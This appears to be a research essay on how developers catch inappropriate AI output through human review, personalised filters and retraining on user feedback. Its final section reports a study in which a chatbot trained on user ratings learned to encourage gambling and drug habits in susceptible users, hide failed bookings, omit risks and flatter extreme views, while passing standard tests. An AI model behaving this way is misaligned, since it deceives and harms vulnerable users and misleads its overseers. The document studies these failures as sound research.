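If users of the imagined writing assistant overlooked 86% of bad drafts, as these testers did with dangerous commands, the slip-through rate with one draft would rise from 0.1% to nearly 0.9%, and review would hardly be worth the effort. Real users are probably more careful, since the testers had none of their own files at risk. A dangerous command is also harder to recognise than an insult. The fall to 5% fits the idea that people stop looking, but testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been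 hastier to begin with.

By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had set up rules that let it run some commands without asking permission, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

People may instead have been supervising differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have been monitoring the work instead of approving actions in advance. Most interruptions with a known reason were about ordinary matters, such as missing technical details or slowness. People who stay for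 750 sessions are also not typical of those who start.

Interrupting an agent works for code because a programmer can usually restore it, but it would not help the bereaved colleague once the agent had sent the email.

Anthropic responded by having an automated check review each action by default, and this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. As Google did with pronouns, the company decided not to rely only on the user's final decision. The figures come from an announcement defending this change, so Anthropic had an incentive to publish numbers that make human review look bad. The result is still hard to dismiss because it is consistent with the research on rare targets and the careless approvals in the email experiments.

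### What the companies didn't count

The other records have the same selection problem. Cursor and GitHub published their figures to present new models, and a company has little reason to announce a version that users liked less. Many of the figures are also relative, so a 28% higher acceptance rate could mean a rise from 10% to 12.8% or from 50% to 64%. Users would have a much larger share of suggestions to reject in the first case.

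None of these companies reports how many inappropriate suggestions users saw, or how many they accepted. Smart Reply helped with 10% of the replies that people sent from Inbox on their phones, but nobody outside Google can say how many of those replies hurt someone, and Google might not know either. Its engineers weren't allowed to read users' emails and saw only statistics on anonymised sentences that many people had used. This rule protected users' privacy, but a "Sounds good!" sent in answer to bad news would look like any other successful suggestion.

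Outsiders can test some of this with public material. In *EnronSR*, Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) collected Smart Reply's suggestions for emails from the energy company Enron and compared them with the replies people had written. The suggestions differed from the human replies in length, sentiment and meaning, and in which emails got a reply. GPT-3, which composes its own text, came significantly closer to the human replies. But Shay and colleagues warn that it offered no guarantee of quality or safety, a problem Google had tried to avoid by choosing Smart Reply's suggestions from a fixed pool.

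## Studies of disagreement and prototypes of personalised filters

Google's fixed pool of replies and its ban on gendered pronouns applied to every user. A personalised filter is worth building only if people disagree about what is inappropriate and the filter can learn a user's view from the little feedback most users will give.

### How much people disagree

Microsoft's email program Outlook suggests replies to emails. In *I Can’t Reply with That*, a study done at Microsoft, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) first interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about such suggestions. Some had assumed that clicking on a suggestion would send it immediately, without giving them a chance to approve the email. One participant found about half of the suggestions impolite because they were so curt, and had seen a messaging app offer replies that were "sad for a happy thing, but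 happy for a sad thing".

The team then wrote 132 short emails and paired each with a questionable reply. Most of the replies (84%) came, unchanged or lightly edited, from suggestions that a large email provider was using in 2019. The researchers varied whether each email supposedly came from a supervisor, coworker, mentor, friend, sibling or parent. They asked 259 people to rate the replies, say whether they would send them unchanged, and improve them.

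People rewrote the reply in 70% of cases, but the researchers had picked these replies for their faults, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real suggestions are bad. The more informative result is that replies whose mood clashed with the email, such as "That's too bad" in answer to news of good health, were rated less appropriate than plainly impolite ones. The draft that cheerfully asks a bereaved colleague about a deadline has the same fault.

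The recipient made only a small difference. People would have sent 36% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 40% to a parent. The gap was somewhat wider for unprofessional replies such as "Yup". A filter that ignores the recipient would get many cases right, but would make its mistakes in cases where they could get somebody fired.

Two of the same researchers later helped study whether suggestions should adapt to the people involved. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, showed 491 people in the United States messages that varied in one feature: a name, a word for a parent, a country, a feature of African American English, or informal spelling. Participants chose between replies and said whether suggestions should never, sometimes or always adapt to that feature.

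Participants were keener on suggestions that adapted to writing style than on ones that adapted to names. About as many people answered "never" as "always" when asked about adapting to dialect. The 14 participants who spoke African American English were more open to adaptation than the rest, though one participant warned that a machine speaking in dialect could cause offence. Even people who wanted suggestions to follow social norms disagreed about the norms. One thought an informal reply to a father could be badly received, while another thought slang was fine within the family.

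Participants' stated principles also didn't always match their choices. Some said that a name is a less certain guide to gender than a word like "Dad". But participants preferred stereotypical pronouns about as often for the names Michael and Jennifer (41%) as for parents (44%). A filter built from what users write on a settings page may therefore block replies they would have picked.

The largest of these studies, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), deals with posts by humans. In it, 17,280 people in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each comment. All five gave the same rating for only 15% of the comments. This figure exaggerates how common disagreement is, because the researchers deliberately included many comments of the kind that had divided people in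 a pilot study, and they counted even a one-point difference on a five-point scale as disagreement.

People differed about reasons even more than about ratings. When all five found a comment toxic, they chose the same set of labels, such as "insult" or "threat", in only 0.4% of cases. Flagging forms like the one eBay tested ask users for this kind of label, so a developer who sorts flags by reason relies on labels that users don't agree on.

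Some of the disagreement is related to people's beliefs, identities and experiences. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic posts. People who had only seen others attacked were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had got used to such posts.

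### How a personalised filter works

Many filters start with a score. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) gives each output a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for output that is more likely to be offensive. The filter blocks an output for a user if

score(output) ≥ threshold(user)

A general filter uses one threshold for everybody. Suppose the brisk reply to the bereaved colleague scores 0.3, a joke with a swear word 0.6 and a threat 0.95. If users could choose their own thresholds, a user with a threshold of 0.9 would see the joke and a user with a threshold of 0.5 wouldn't. But no threshold can block the brisk reply and keep the joke, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

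To change the order, the filter has to learn what this user dislikes. One way is for the user to mark examples as "keep" or "remove" and for the software to train a small classifier on them. The software can save the user some work by selecting the examples whose classification is least certain for the user to mark, a method called active learning.

Another way is to use earlier users' judgements. Suppose two people have already judged thousands of drafts, and a new user blocks a draft that the first would have blocked with a probability of 80% and the second with 20%. If the filter initially weighted both people equally, Bayes' rule now gives the first a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The first person would block another draft, which the new user hasn't seen, with a probability of 90%, and the second with 30%. The predicted probability that the new user would block it rises from 60% to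 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

A filter can also work from written rules. The user comments that the reply shouldn't have mentioned work, and a language model turns this into an instruction such as "When a message mentions a death, offer condolences and leave out practical questions." The developer can add the rule to the drafting model's instructions or give it to a second model that checks the drafts. One comment can then cover many future emails, but it can cover too many, since some bereaved people write because they need a practical answer.

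### Why it starts slowly

Someone who reads 50 chatbot replies a day and flags one in a thousand would flag one reply every 20 days. If a filter needed eight flags to roughly predict this person's taste, collecting them would take more than five months. If it needed 35, collecting them would take nearly two years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the new one would make different mistakes.

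The 999 unflagged replies are less useful than they seem. If this person flags only 5% of bad replies, there are 20 bad replies for every flag, and a filter that treats silence as approval counts the other 19 as acceptable. The flag can also be wrong, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed.

Recommendation services have the same problem, called a cold start, with new customers. A developer can shorten it by asking users for judgements at the outset, using other people's data, or deriving a rule from each complaint, and researchers have tried all three.

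### Moving the threshold

Kumar and colleagues tested the simplest kind of personalisation with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. The filter matched people's wishes about what to see 37% of the time with the best single threshold for everybody and 68% of the time with the best threshold for each person, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement.

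That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had chosen the single threshold for its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked items that people wanted blocked) with recall (the share of unwanted items that the filter blocks). Its precision was only 35%, so most of the items it blocked were ones people wanted to see, and blocking nothing would have been more accurate.

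The personal thresholds also had an easy test. Kumar and colleagues fitted each one to a person's ratings but don't describe testing it on other comments. With only 20 ratings, a threshold can fit partly by luck. Anyone who wanted nothing blocked got a threshold that blocked nothing, which was bound to match their ratings. For 22% of people, the best threshold was zero, so their personalised filter would have blocked every comment.

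Thresholds set for groups did much worse than thresholds set for individuals. Separate thresholds for age groups improved accuracy by 21%, but separate thresholds by political view or LGBTQ+ identity didn't improve it. LGBTQ+ people objected to more comments on average, but knowing that someone is LGBTQ+ reveals little about which comments that person would block.

Some errors can't be fixed by adjusting a threshold. Perspective gave a score of 0.83 to a compliment that contained a swear word, although all the raters had found the compliment harmless. A user who wanted to see it would have had to let in everything else with a score up to 0.83.

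### Labels, keywords or instructions

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways of building a filter from scratch. They recruited 37 people who couldn't program, most of them students, and asked them to imagine that their own videos about gun control had gone viral. Each participant marked 100 real YouTube comments as "keep" or "remove", and these judgements served as the test for their filters. Everyone then had 15 minutes to build each of three filters: one by labelling more comments, one by writing keyword rules, and one by describing unwanted comments to GPT-4.

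| Compared with written descriptions | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling examples | 0.21 lower | No clear difference | 0.14 lower |
| Keyword rules | 0.23 lower | No clear difference | 0.11 lower |

Filters based on descriptions caught more of the unwanted comments and, on average, reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes. After that, participants struggled. They tended to add descriptions of new kinds of unwanted comment rather than narrow the existing ones, so the filters caught more without becoming more precise. One participant couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from harmless uses of words like "shoot". Another pasted in an unwanted comment as an example, and the filter still let it through.

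GPT-4 is old, and a current model would presumably handle such distinctions better, but it would still lack any information the user hadn't managed to put into words. Participants who had only a feeling about what bothered them found labelling easiest, and participants overall rated it the least demanding method. Those with a particular event in mind preferred keywords, and no method was a clear favourite.

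These results are hard to apply to AI output, because a filter that works well on YouTube could make a chatbot unusable if unwanted replies are rare. The comments came from an unmoderated channel, and the researchers selected them so that an automatic score rated nearly half as toxic. Suppose a filter catches 80% of unwanted items and wrongly blocks 10% of the others. If half of all items are unwanted, 89% of its blocks are correct. If one in a thousand is unwanted, fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct, and the user loses about 100 good replies for each bad one the chatbot produces.

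### From a complaint to a rule

At Google, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) built *ConstitutionMaker*, a tool that turns a user's reactions to a chatbot into rules for it. At every turn, the tool shows three replies from the chatbot. The user can praise, criticise or rewrite one, and can pick a reason from a list that the software generates. A language model then writes the rule and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. When one participant complained that a travel chatbot had ignored the user's interests, the tool wrote a rule to ask about those interests before suggesting an itinerary.

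Fourteen professionals with some experience of prompts spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 with a plain version, which showed one reply at a time and left them to write the rules themselves. They produced on average 6.8 rules with the full tool and 4.4 with the plain one. They also found the full tool much less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale), and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

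Showing alternatives changed what people gave feedback on. With one reply on screen, they mostly wrote rules when something had gone wrong. With three, they usually looked for the best one and praised it, and 42% of the rules came from praise. One participant said she didn't know what was missing from a reply until she saw another that had it. Alternatives are useful for the cold start because a user who chooses among drafts supplies a judgement every time, rather than once in a thousand replies. But most of these judgements will be about which draft is better, and few will involve an offensive one.

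Nobody measured whether the chatbots' replies improved. Participants felt that their rules guided the chatbot better, but they formed this impression in 20 minutes with chatbots for food and holidays. Rules could also be too vague, too specific or in conflict with one another. The tool's users had been told to aim for at least ten rules per chatbot, which few people would do for a product they had just installed.

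### Learning from eight choices

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) tested the borrowing method in apps whose screens a model designs on request. In their April 2026 study, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, 20 people compared the same 600 pairs of screens. On average, two people preferred the same screen 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some liked dark colours and others light ones, and some cared about pictures while others wanted readable text.

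The system asks a new user about the eight pairs that should best reveal which of the earlier people this user resembles. Answering takes two to three minutes. The system then uses the earlier people's choices between similar screens to predict which of two new screens the user would choose, giving more weight to people with similar taste.

The system's predictions were right 61.1% of the time before a new user had answered anything and 62.1% after eight answers. Nearly all of its accuracy came from what people in general liked, and the user's own answers added one percentage point.

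The method looks better in a second test, in which twelve new users compared screens that a model had just generated. They preferred the screen chosen by this method in 60% of comparisons, and the one chosen by a language model that had read their own description of their taste in 51%. Choosing between concrete examples apparently captured something that people had left out of their descriptions. However, none of the rival methods used the earlier people's choices without the new user's answers, so the study can't separate the benefit of knowing the new user's taste from the benefit of having 20 other people's choices.

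It also measured taste rather than harm. People probably agree more about death threats than about dark colours, and if so, a general filter can already remove most of what they would want removed. They disagree more about tact, but a similar system for that would need someone to collect earlier users' judgements of many tactless replies.

### A filter for imaginary people

The one study here that measured inappropriate AI output with and without personalisation is about pictures. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed how an image generator works for each user instead of blocking finished pictures. Inside the generator, a small added component combines two signals:

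result = signal from the request + signal from the user's profile

The researchers trained this component on pairs of pictures, one harmless and one showing something like violence or self-harm. The harmless picture counted as better if the user's profile banned the subject, and the harmful one counted as better if the profile allowed the subject and the request included it.

Two automatic classifiers then scored the results for inappropriate content. For the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the score fell from 0.58 without the component to 0.39 with the most permissive of five test profiles and 0.10 with the strictest. The best general safety method lowered it to 0.47. The component's effect is large, but about two-fifths of the largest drop occurred even with the profile meant to allow nearly everything, so the component works partly like a general filter.

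The component was less good at matching individual limits. A language model classified 68% of the pictures as fitting the user's profile, compared with 57% for the best method that only changed the request. It also did worse on harmful subjects that weren't in the component's training data.

The researchers invented all the users by combining attributes such as age, gender, religion and health into 1,000 profiles, then used a language model to guess what each user would want to avoid. The results show that the generator can follow such a profile, but not whether the profile of a religious 60-year-old woman with a heart condition, for example, matches what a real woman like her would want to avoid.

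| Study | What people or software judged | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues; Lucy and colleagues | Prepared email replies | Opinions of the replies, with no filter |
| Kumar and colleagues | Posts by humans | Agreement with people's ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | YouTube comments | Agreement with each person's own labels |
| Petridis and colleagues | Replies from two chatbots | Number of rules, and users' impressions |
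| Peng and colleagues | Generated app screens | Which screen people preferred |
| Lei and colleagues | Generated pictures | Inappropriate content, as scored by software |

No study in the table counts the offensive or tactless replies that real people got from a chatbot before and after they had a personal filter.

### What users shouldn't be able to switch off

One of the example profiles bans violence but allows self-harm, so the training rule for pictures teaches the generator to favour pictures of self-harm for that user. A real person who wants such pictures may be the one they would hurt most. The question about going without food, which is dangerous when someone with anorexia asks it, also shows that people aren't always good judges of what is safe for them.

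Lei and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed minimum of filtering for all users. Material such as child abuse imagery would stay blocked whatever the user's settings, and personalisation would cover only matters on which people can reasonably differ. The minimum would also protect people who never see the settings, such as a classmate whom a user wants to humiliate.

The ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected also support general rules. When people didn't want to see a comment themselves, about 70% of the time they also thought it shouldn't be online at all. A personal filter only partly gives them what they want, because it hides the comment from them but leaves it up for everybody else. The experiments on retraining need to establish how much of users' feedback on chatbots applies to all users in this way.

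One objection to a fixed minimum is that whoever decides what goes into it has power over everyone. Lei and colleagues excluded illegal content, copyright infringement and political content from personalisation. Many people would want to make their own choice about political content, and a government could easily misuse a list that includes it. This is a good reason to keep the list short and public, but not to drop it, since a company without a fixed minimum would have to let users turn off every protection for other people.

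### What the filter has to know

More personal protection needs more sensitive information, such as a sign that the user has anorexia. Some of the people Lucy and colleagues asked called it "creepy" for suggestions to retain personal details, especially ones the system had guessed correctly. Even a plain list of blocked subjects can reveal private information, since a user who blocks every mention of miscarriage tells the company something she may not have told her friends.

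Guessing at such details risks stereotyping people. Robertson and colleagues warn that if women hedge more in their emails, a personalised system could learn to offer them more hedging and so entrench the habit. People also write differently to different groups, so a system trained on someone's old messages could suggest a religious greeting from family emails in a message to a client.

One reply is to let users state their limits instead of inferring them. The experiments with pictures partly support this. On an older image generator, a list of banned and allowed subjects reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 79% to 29%, while the demographic profile alone reduced it only to 51%. Using both reduced it to 27%. The profile also raised the share of pictures that respected the user's limits from 51% to 64%. A developer could reasonably decide that this improvement doesn't justify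 keeping a record of every user's religion and mental health.

Users also need to see what information about them the system is using. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, instructed its chatbot to show its knowledge of a user through content and tone rather than state it openly. This probably makes conversations feel more natural, but users can't correct a wrong assumption if they can't see that it led to a strange reply.

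Another response is to limit what users reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) concerns a loop in which telling things to an AI agent with a lasting memory leads users to tell it more. One countermeasure in its simulations is a user-side filter that blocks any message stating or confirming one of 24 personal attributes and has the simulated user rewrite it. A stricter version also blocks details that would help a careful reader narrow down an attribute. Such a filter protects privacy but limits personalisation. For example, a person with anorexia who used the stricter version couldn't tell the chatbot about her condition, which it would need to know to answer her safely.

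### Filtering out what one needs to hear

A user with a weak business plan may flag every frank answer as "harsh". A filter that learns from these flags will remove criticism that could have kept them from losing their savings. A model trained to win users' approval causes the same harm, but a personalised filter does so for one person at a time, which makes it harder for others to notice.

Filters that apply to all users of a chatbot already remove useful disagreement by accident. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), which examines such filters, includes a case in which the filter flagged a safe reply that challenged a harmful stereotype, and a refusal replaced it. With a personal filter, a user who believes the stereotype could block such replies on purpose by flagging each correction. Lei and colleagues similarly warn of echo chambers, in which people see only what fits their existing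 tastes.

People have good reasons for not wanting to see some things. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues would use keywords to block news of a bombing that had affected them personally. Adults choose which newspapers to read and when to leave a conversation, and few would accept a company's judgement that they need to read more about their own trauma. The argument for overriding a user's filter is much stronger when it hides a warning about a drug the user has just asked about.

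Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by rewording a reply while keeping its content. For example, they could remove the sarcasm about the business plan and keep the criticism. But rewriting can also lose content. In another case from *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, a reply about meeting people online passed the filter after it was rewritten. It kept its safety advice but no longer named any apps or compared their paid features, and the study's simple measure of usefulness didn't detect this loss.

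A filter could also tell the user that it has hidden something and why. Two of the tools that Wang and colleagues built listed each removed comment with the rule or description that had caused its removal. This lets users find mistakes, such as the removal of a comment that said only "Jessica is the best". But to find them, users have to read what they had asked not to see, and participants differed in how much of that they would tolerate.

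## Laboratory tests of retraining on user feedback

A personalised filter doesn't change the underlying model, which keeps producing the outputs the filter has to catch. Retraining the model could make those outputs rarer for everyone. Researchers have tested retraining on designers' corrections, complaints from real chats and ratings from simulated users. The results ranged from clear improvement to a chatbot that encouraged addicts in their addiction.

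### From a thumb to new weights

To train a model on a thumbs-down, a developer needs the request, the reply and the label. Training also requires a loss, a number that is high when the model fits the labels badly. The software calculates whether a tiny increase in each of the model's weights would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Every reply depends on the same weights, so a complaint about one email can change the replies to quite different requests.

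The established method goes through a reward model, which usually learns from people's choices between two replies. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores predicts the choice:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives a frank answer about a weak business plan a score of 2 and a rude one a score of 0. It then predicts that 88% of people will prefer the frank answer. If fewer people do, training narrows the gap. The developer next trains the main model to raise

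score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how much that costs. Without this penalty, the model could win high scores while losing other qualities, such as correct grammar, according to Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't fit this method well because it uses choices between two replies to the same request. Williams and colleagues point out that companies mostly get ratings of single replies from their users rather than such choices. A developer can train the reward model to predict the thumbs rating itself, or train without a reward model.

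### Learning from one label at a time

KTO leaves it out. The letters stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. For each rated reply, the software compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

change = log(probability of the reply now ÷ probability before)

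*SLIME* (2026) gives a compact version of the loss, which in simplified notation is

thumbs-up: loss = w₁ × (1 − σ(β × (change − drift)))

thumbs-down: loss = w₂ × σ(β × (change − drift))

Drift is again the reference point, defined here as the average change over the model's current replies. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each kind of label counts.

With β and both weights at 1 and no drift, making a liked reply twice as likely lowers its loss from 0.50 to 0.33. Halving the probability of a disliked reply lowers its loss by the same amount. But if the model's replies had become twice as likely on average, the loss for the liked reply would still be 0.50. Training therefore has to pick out what distinguishes liked replies, because making all replies more likely doesn't reduce the loss.

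The curve of σ is nearly flat at both ends, so KTO changes the model very little in response to a rating that strongly conflicts with what the model has already learned. This helps when a user clicks the wrong thumb button, but the model can also fail to learn from a correct rating that is hard to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It matched or beat DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of replies. One KTO model still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples, which matters for products where one kind of rating is rare. However, the labels mostly came from splitting existing pairs into a "good" and a "bad" reply, and the researchers used a language model to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity together. The results therefore don't show how well KTO reduces offensive output when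 it is trained on users' actual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Developers would have to decide how much weight to give bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the good examples slightly more total weight. For preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the bad examples more weight, because avoiding the worst replies matters more there than improving the average one.

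They also prove that when people disagree about two replies and KTO weights good and bad labels equally, its update favours the majority's choice. If 60% of users like a joke and 40% find it cruel, the model becomes more likely to tell it to all of them. They note that many theories of fairness would object to this. Favouring the majority is a reasonable way to deal with stray clicks, but a poor way to decide what is tactful.

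### Why a few sketches beat a thousand rankings

The most encouraging training result comes from an Apple study, *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), in which 21 professional designers gave feedback on app screens that a model had generated as code. Each designer spent about ten minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two screens, writing comments, marking places on the screen and saying what was wrong there, and correcting the design directly.

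The researchers turned all the feedback into pairs of screens, with one marked as better. For comments and marked-up sketches, a language model rewrote the code as the designer had asked, and the new screen counted as better than the original. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. Each reward model then scored about 400,000 new screens, and the main model learned to favour the top-scoring screen for a description over a random one.

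| Feedback | Examples collected | Researchers agreed which screen was better | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49% | The worst of the six compared |
| Comments | 152 | 57% | No clear gain |
| Marked-up sketches | 181 | 64% | The best of the six |
| Direct corrections | 64 | 76% | Better than the original |

The agreement figures come from six researchers who picked the better screen without knowing the designer's choice, so 49% is no better than chance. Rankings were quick to collect, at nearly five a minute, but the designers often had to choose between two flawed screens. A marked-up sketch showed what to change and where, while comments tended to be more general, such as "poor information hierarchy", and gave the software little guidance.

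Like a ranking, a thumbs-down doesn't show the developer which part of a reply was bad or what would have been better. Letting users mark the sentence that hurt them, or keeping the version they rewrote, would probably give a model more to learn from per click, although Wu and colleagues tested screens rather than messages.

The final comparison also rested on 405 choices about design by the same six researchers. The designers were experts who had been asked to help, whereas ordinary chatbot users give feedback while trying to do something else.

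### What complaints in real chats taught a model

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used feedback from two large collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M, in which people praised a reply, said it was wrong or asked for the same thing again. Users gave this feedback in their messages rather than by pressing a button, so the researchers used a language model to find it. On conversations they had labelled by hand, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it marked as feedback was not feedback.

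Even the praise that the software recognised was a questionable basis for training. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Training on this praise would weaken refusals in the same way as training on complaints about refusals.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One was KTO on praise and complaints. In another, a stronger model wrote new answers to the requests that had drawn complaints, and the small model learned to imitate them. The stronger model saw the user's complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. GPT-4 scored the results on a set of short questions and on a set of longer, more complex ones. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

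| Training | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 26.0 | 3.1 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.2 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint not shown | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.9 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 31.8 |

KTO improved Mistral but had almost no effect on Vicuna. Showing the stronger model the user's complaint improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones. Results on long questions also worsened with the other collection of chats. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer what users want but haven't said may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

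Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. For the LMSYS chats, the answer written with the user's complaint beat the one written without it only 19% of the time, and only 48% of the time even when the reward model was given the complaint. They concluded that feedback from real chats is a noisy signal for training.

### Is the feedback noisy, or the judge?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) think the feedback is good and the AI judges are at fault. They collected 1,000 complaints from real chats and had two models revise the replies, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem.

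| Model revising the reply | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

They ran the same test on replies in which they had planted an error. For example, they cut the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 49% to 81%. Feedback that only marked the reply as wrong, as a thumbs-down with no reason does, added about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

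Don-Yehiya and colleagues next used an AI judge to choose the better revision overall. For the real chats, it chose the revision written without the complaint more often than the one written with it, as Liu and colleagues' reward model had. So Don-Yehiya's team looked only at cases where the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other hadn't. The judge chose the fixed reply in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

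They attribute this to a model's difficulty in recognising corrections it couldn't have made itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions of replies with planted errors, it picked the fixed one 88% of the time if it could have fixed the problem unaided, but 72% if it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also changed the style more, and this polish seems to have made the judge more likely to pick them.

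This argument is convincing for the planted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong and people who checked a sample of the results agreed well with the AI checker. It is weaker for real chats, because the rise from 70% to 89% depends on the checker, and agreement between people and the checker was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The checker also saw the user's complaint. A revision written to satisfy a complaint will do so more often than one written without seeing it, whether or not the user was right.

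The feedback that the researchers excluded matters even more for inappropriate output. They kept only the 47.9% of complaints that another model judged would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. That model's instructions gave "I don't like your tone" as an example of irrelevant feedback, so a complaint about a cheerful question about a deadline in a condolence email might well have been excluded. The rule is sensible for retraining a shared model, and it leaves most questions of tone to personalised filters.

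### From fixing one answer to changing the next

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise a reply using the user's complaint about it, without changing the models' weights. The same thing happens when a user tells a chatbot to try again. Retraining has to improve the next reply for a different person who hasn't complained yet. The researchers expect their result to carry over to training but didn't test it. Liu and colleagues did train their models, and the scores were mixed. A judge that overlooks corrections is less likely to explain those scores, because the test questions came without complaints, so the replies had nothing to correct.

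Kongsilp tracked later behaviour for much longer, in 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. A very small model worked on tasks by day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Most of the lives took place in an imitation online shop.

When the true result determined what the model learned, its average score rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work improved nearly as fast, then lost most of their gains. Kongsilp also built a separate program to interpret the shopper's reaction. One version mistook polite goodbyes for approval, including one from a shopper who thanked the model for trying and left without the shoes. In three of the five runs with this version, the model collapsed after the first night, when it had learned from one to three such failures.

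An improved version first checked whether the reaction was a judgment of the result. It mistook 1% of polite complaints and goodbyes for success, down from 16%. For two weeks, four of its five lives did almost as well as those with the true result, but their scores fell to 9–22 by day 60. At most a tenth of their lessons were failures, but clear approval was so rare that they learned only about two lessons a day. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

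Interpreting feedback more accurately couldn't help in the customer-service test mentioned earlier, because customers couldn't see the result. 80% of the lessons came from failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks solved by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%.

The feedback doesn't explain all of that drop, because models trained only on real successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. With three lives in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised. Models that learned from customers' thanks dropped from 25% to 2%, while those that learned from real successes rose from 28% to 35%.

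In the shop test, the model learned little beyond completing a purchase, and collapse meant that it stopped buying. Tact is a subtler skill, but polite feedback would mislead a developer there too, since a bereaved colleague will probably write "thank you" even for a clumsy condolence email.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

Williams and colleagues studied users who can't see what the chatbot did, like Kongsilp's customers, and users who reward harmful replies even when they can see them. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies as those users would, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Each of the four settings gave the chatbot a different dishonest or harmful way to get good ratings.

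| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a problem such as gambling or drug use | Support for carrying on | To encourage the habit |
| A booking fails where the user can't see it | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
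| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the gambling and drug conversations, the researchers then made most users sensible and only 2% easily led. The chatbot gave nearly everyone proper advice and encouraged the harmful habit only in the 2%, whom it could recognise from descriptions of their character. It still singled them out when the researchers didn't describe them as gullible. Treating the two groups differently got the highest ratings from both.

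A developer would have trouble noticing the harmful advice, because the average user is well served and the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change when only 2% of users were susceptible. Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

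As one of two remedies, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have believed the problem was solved.

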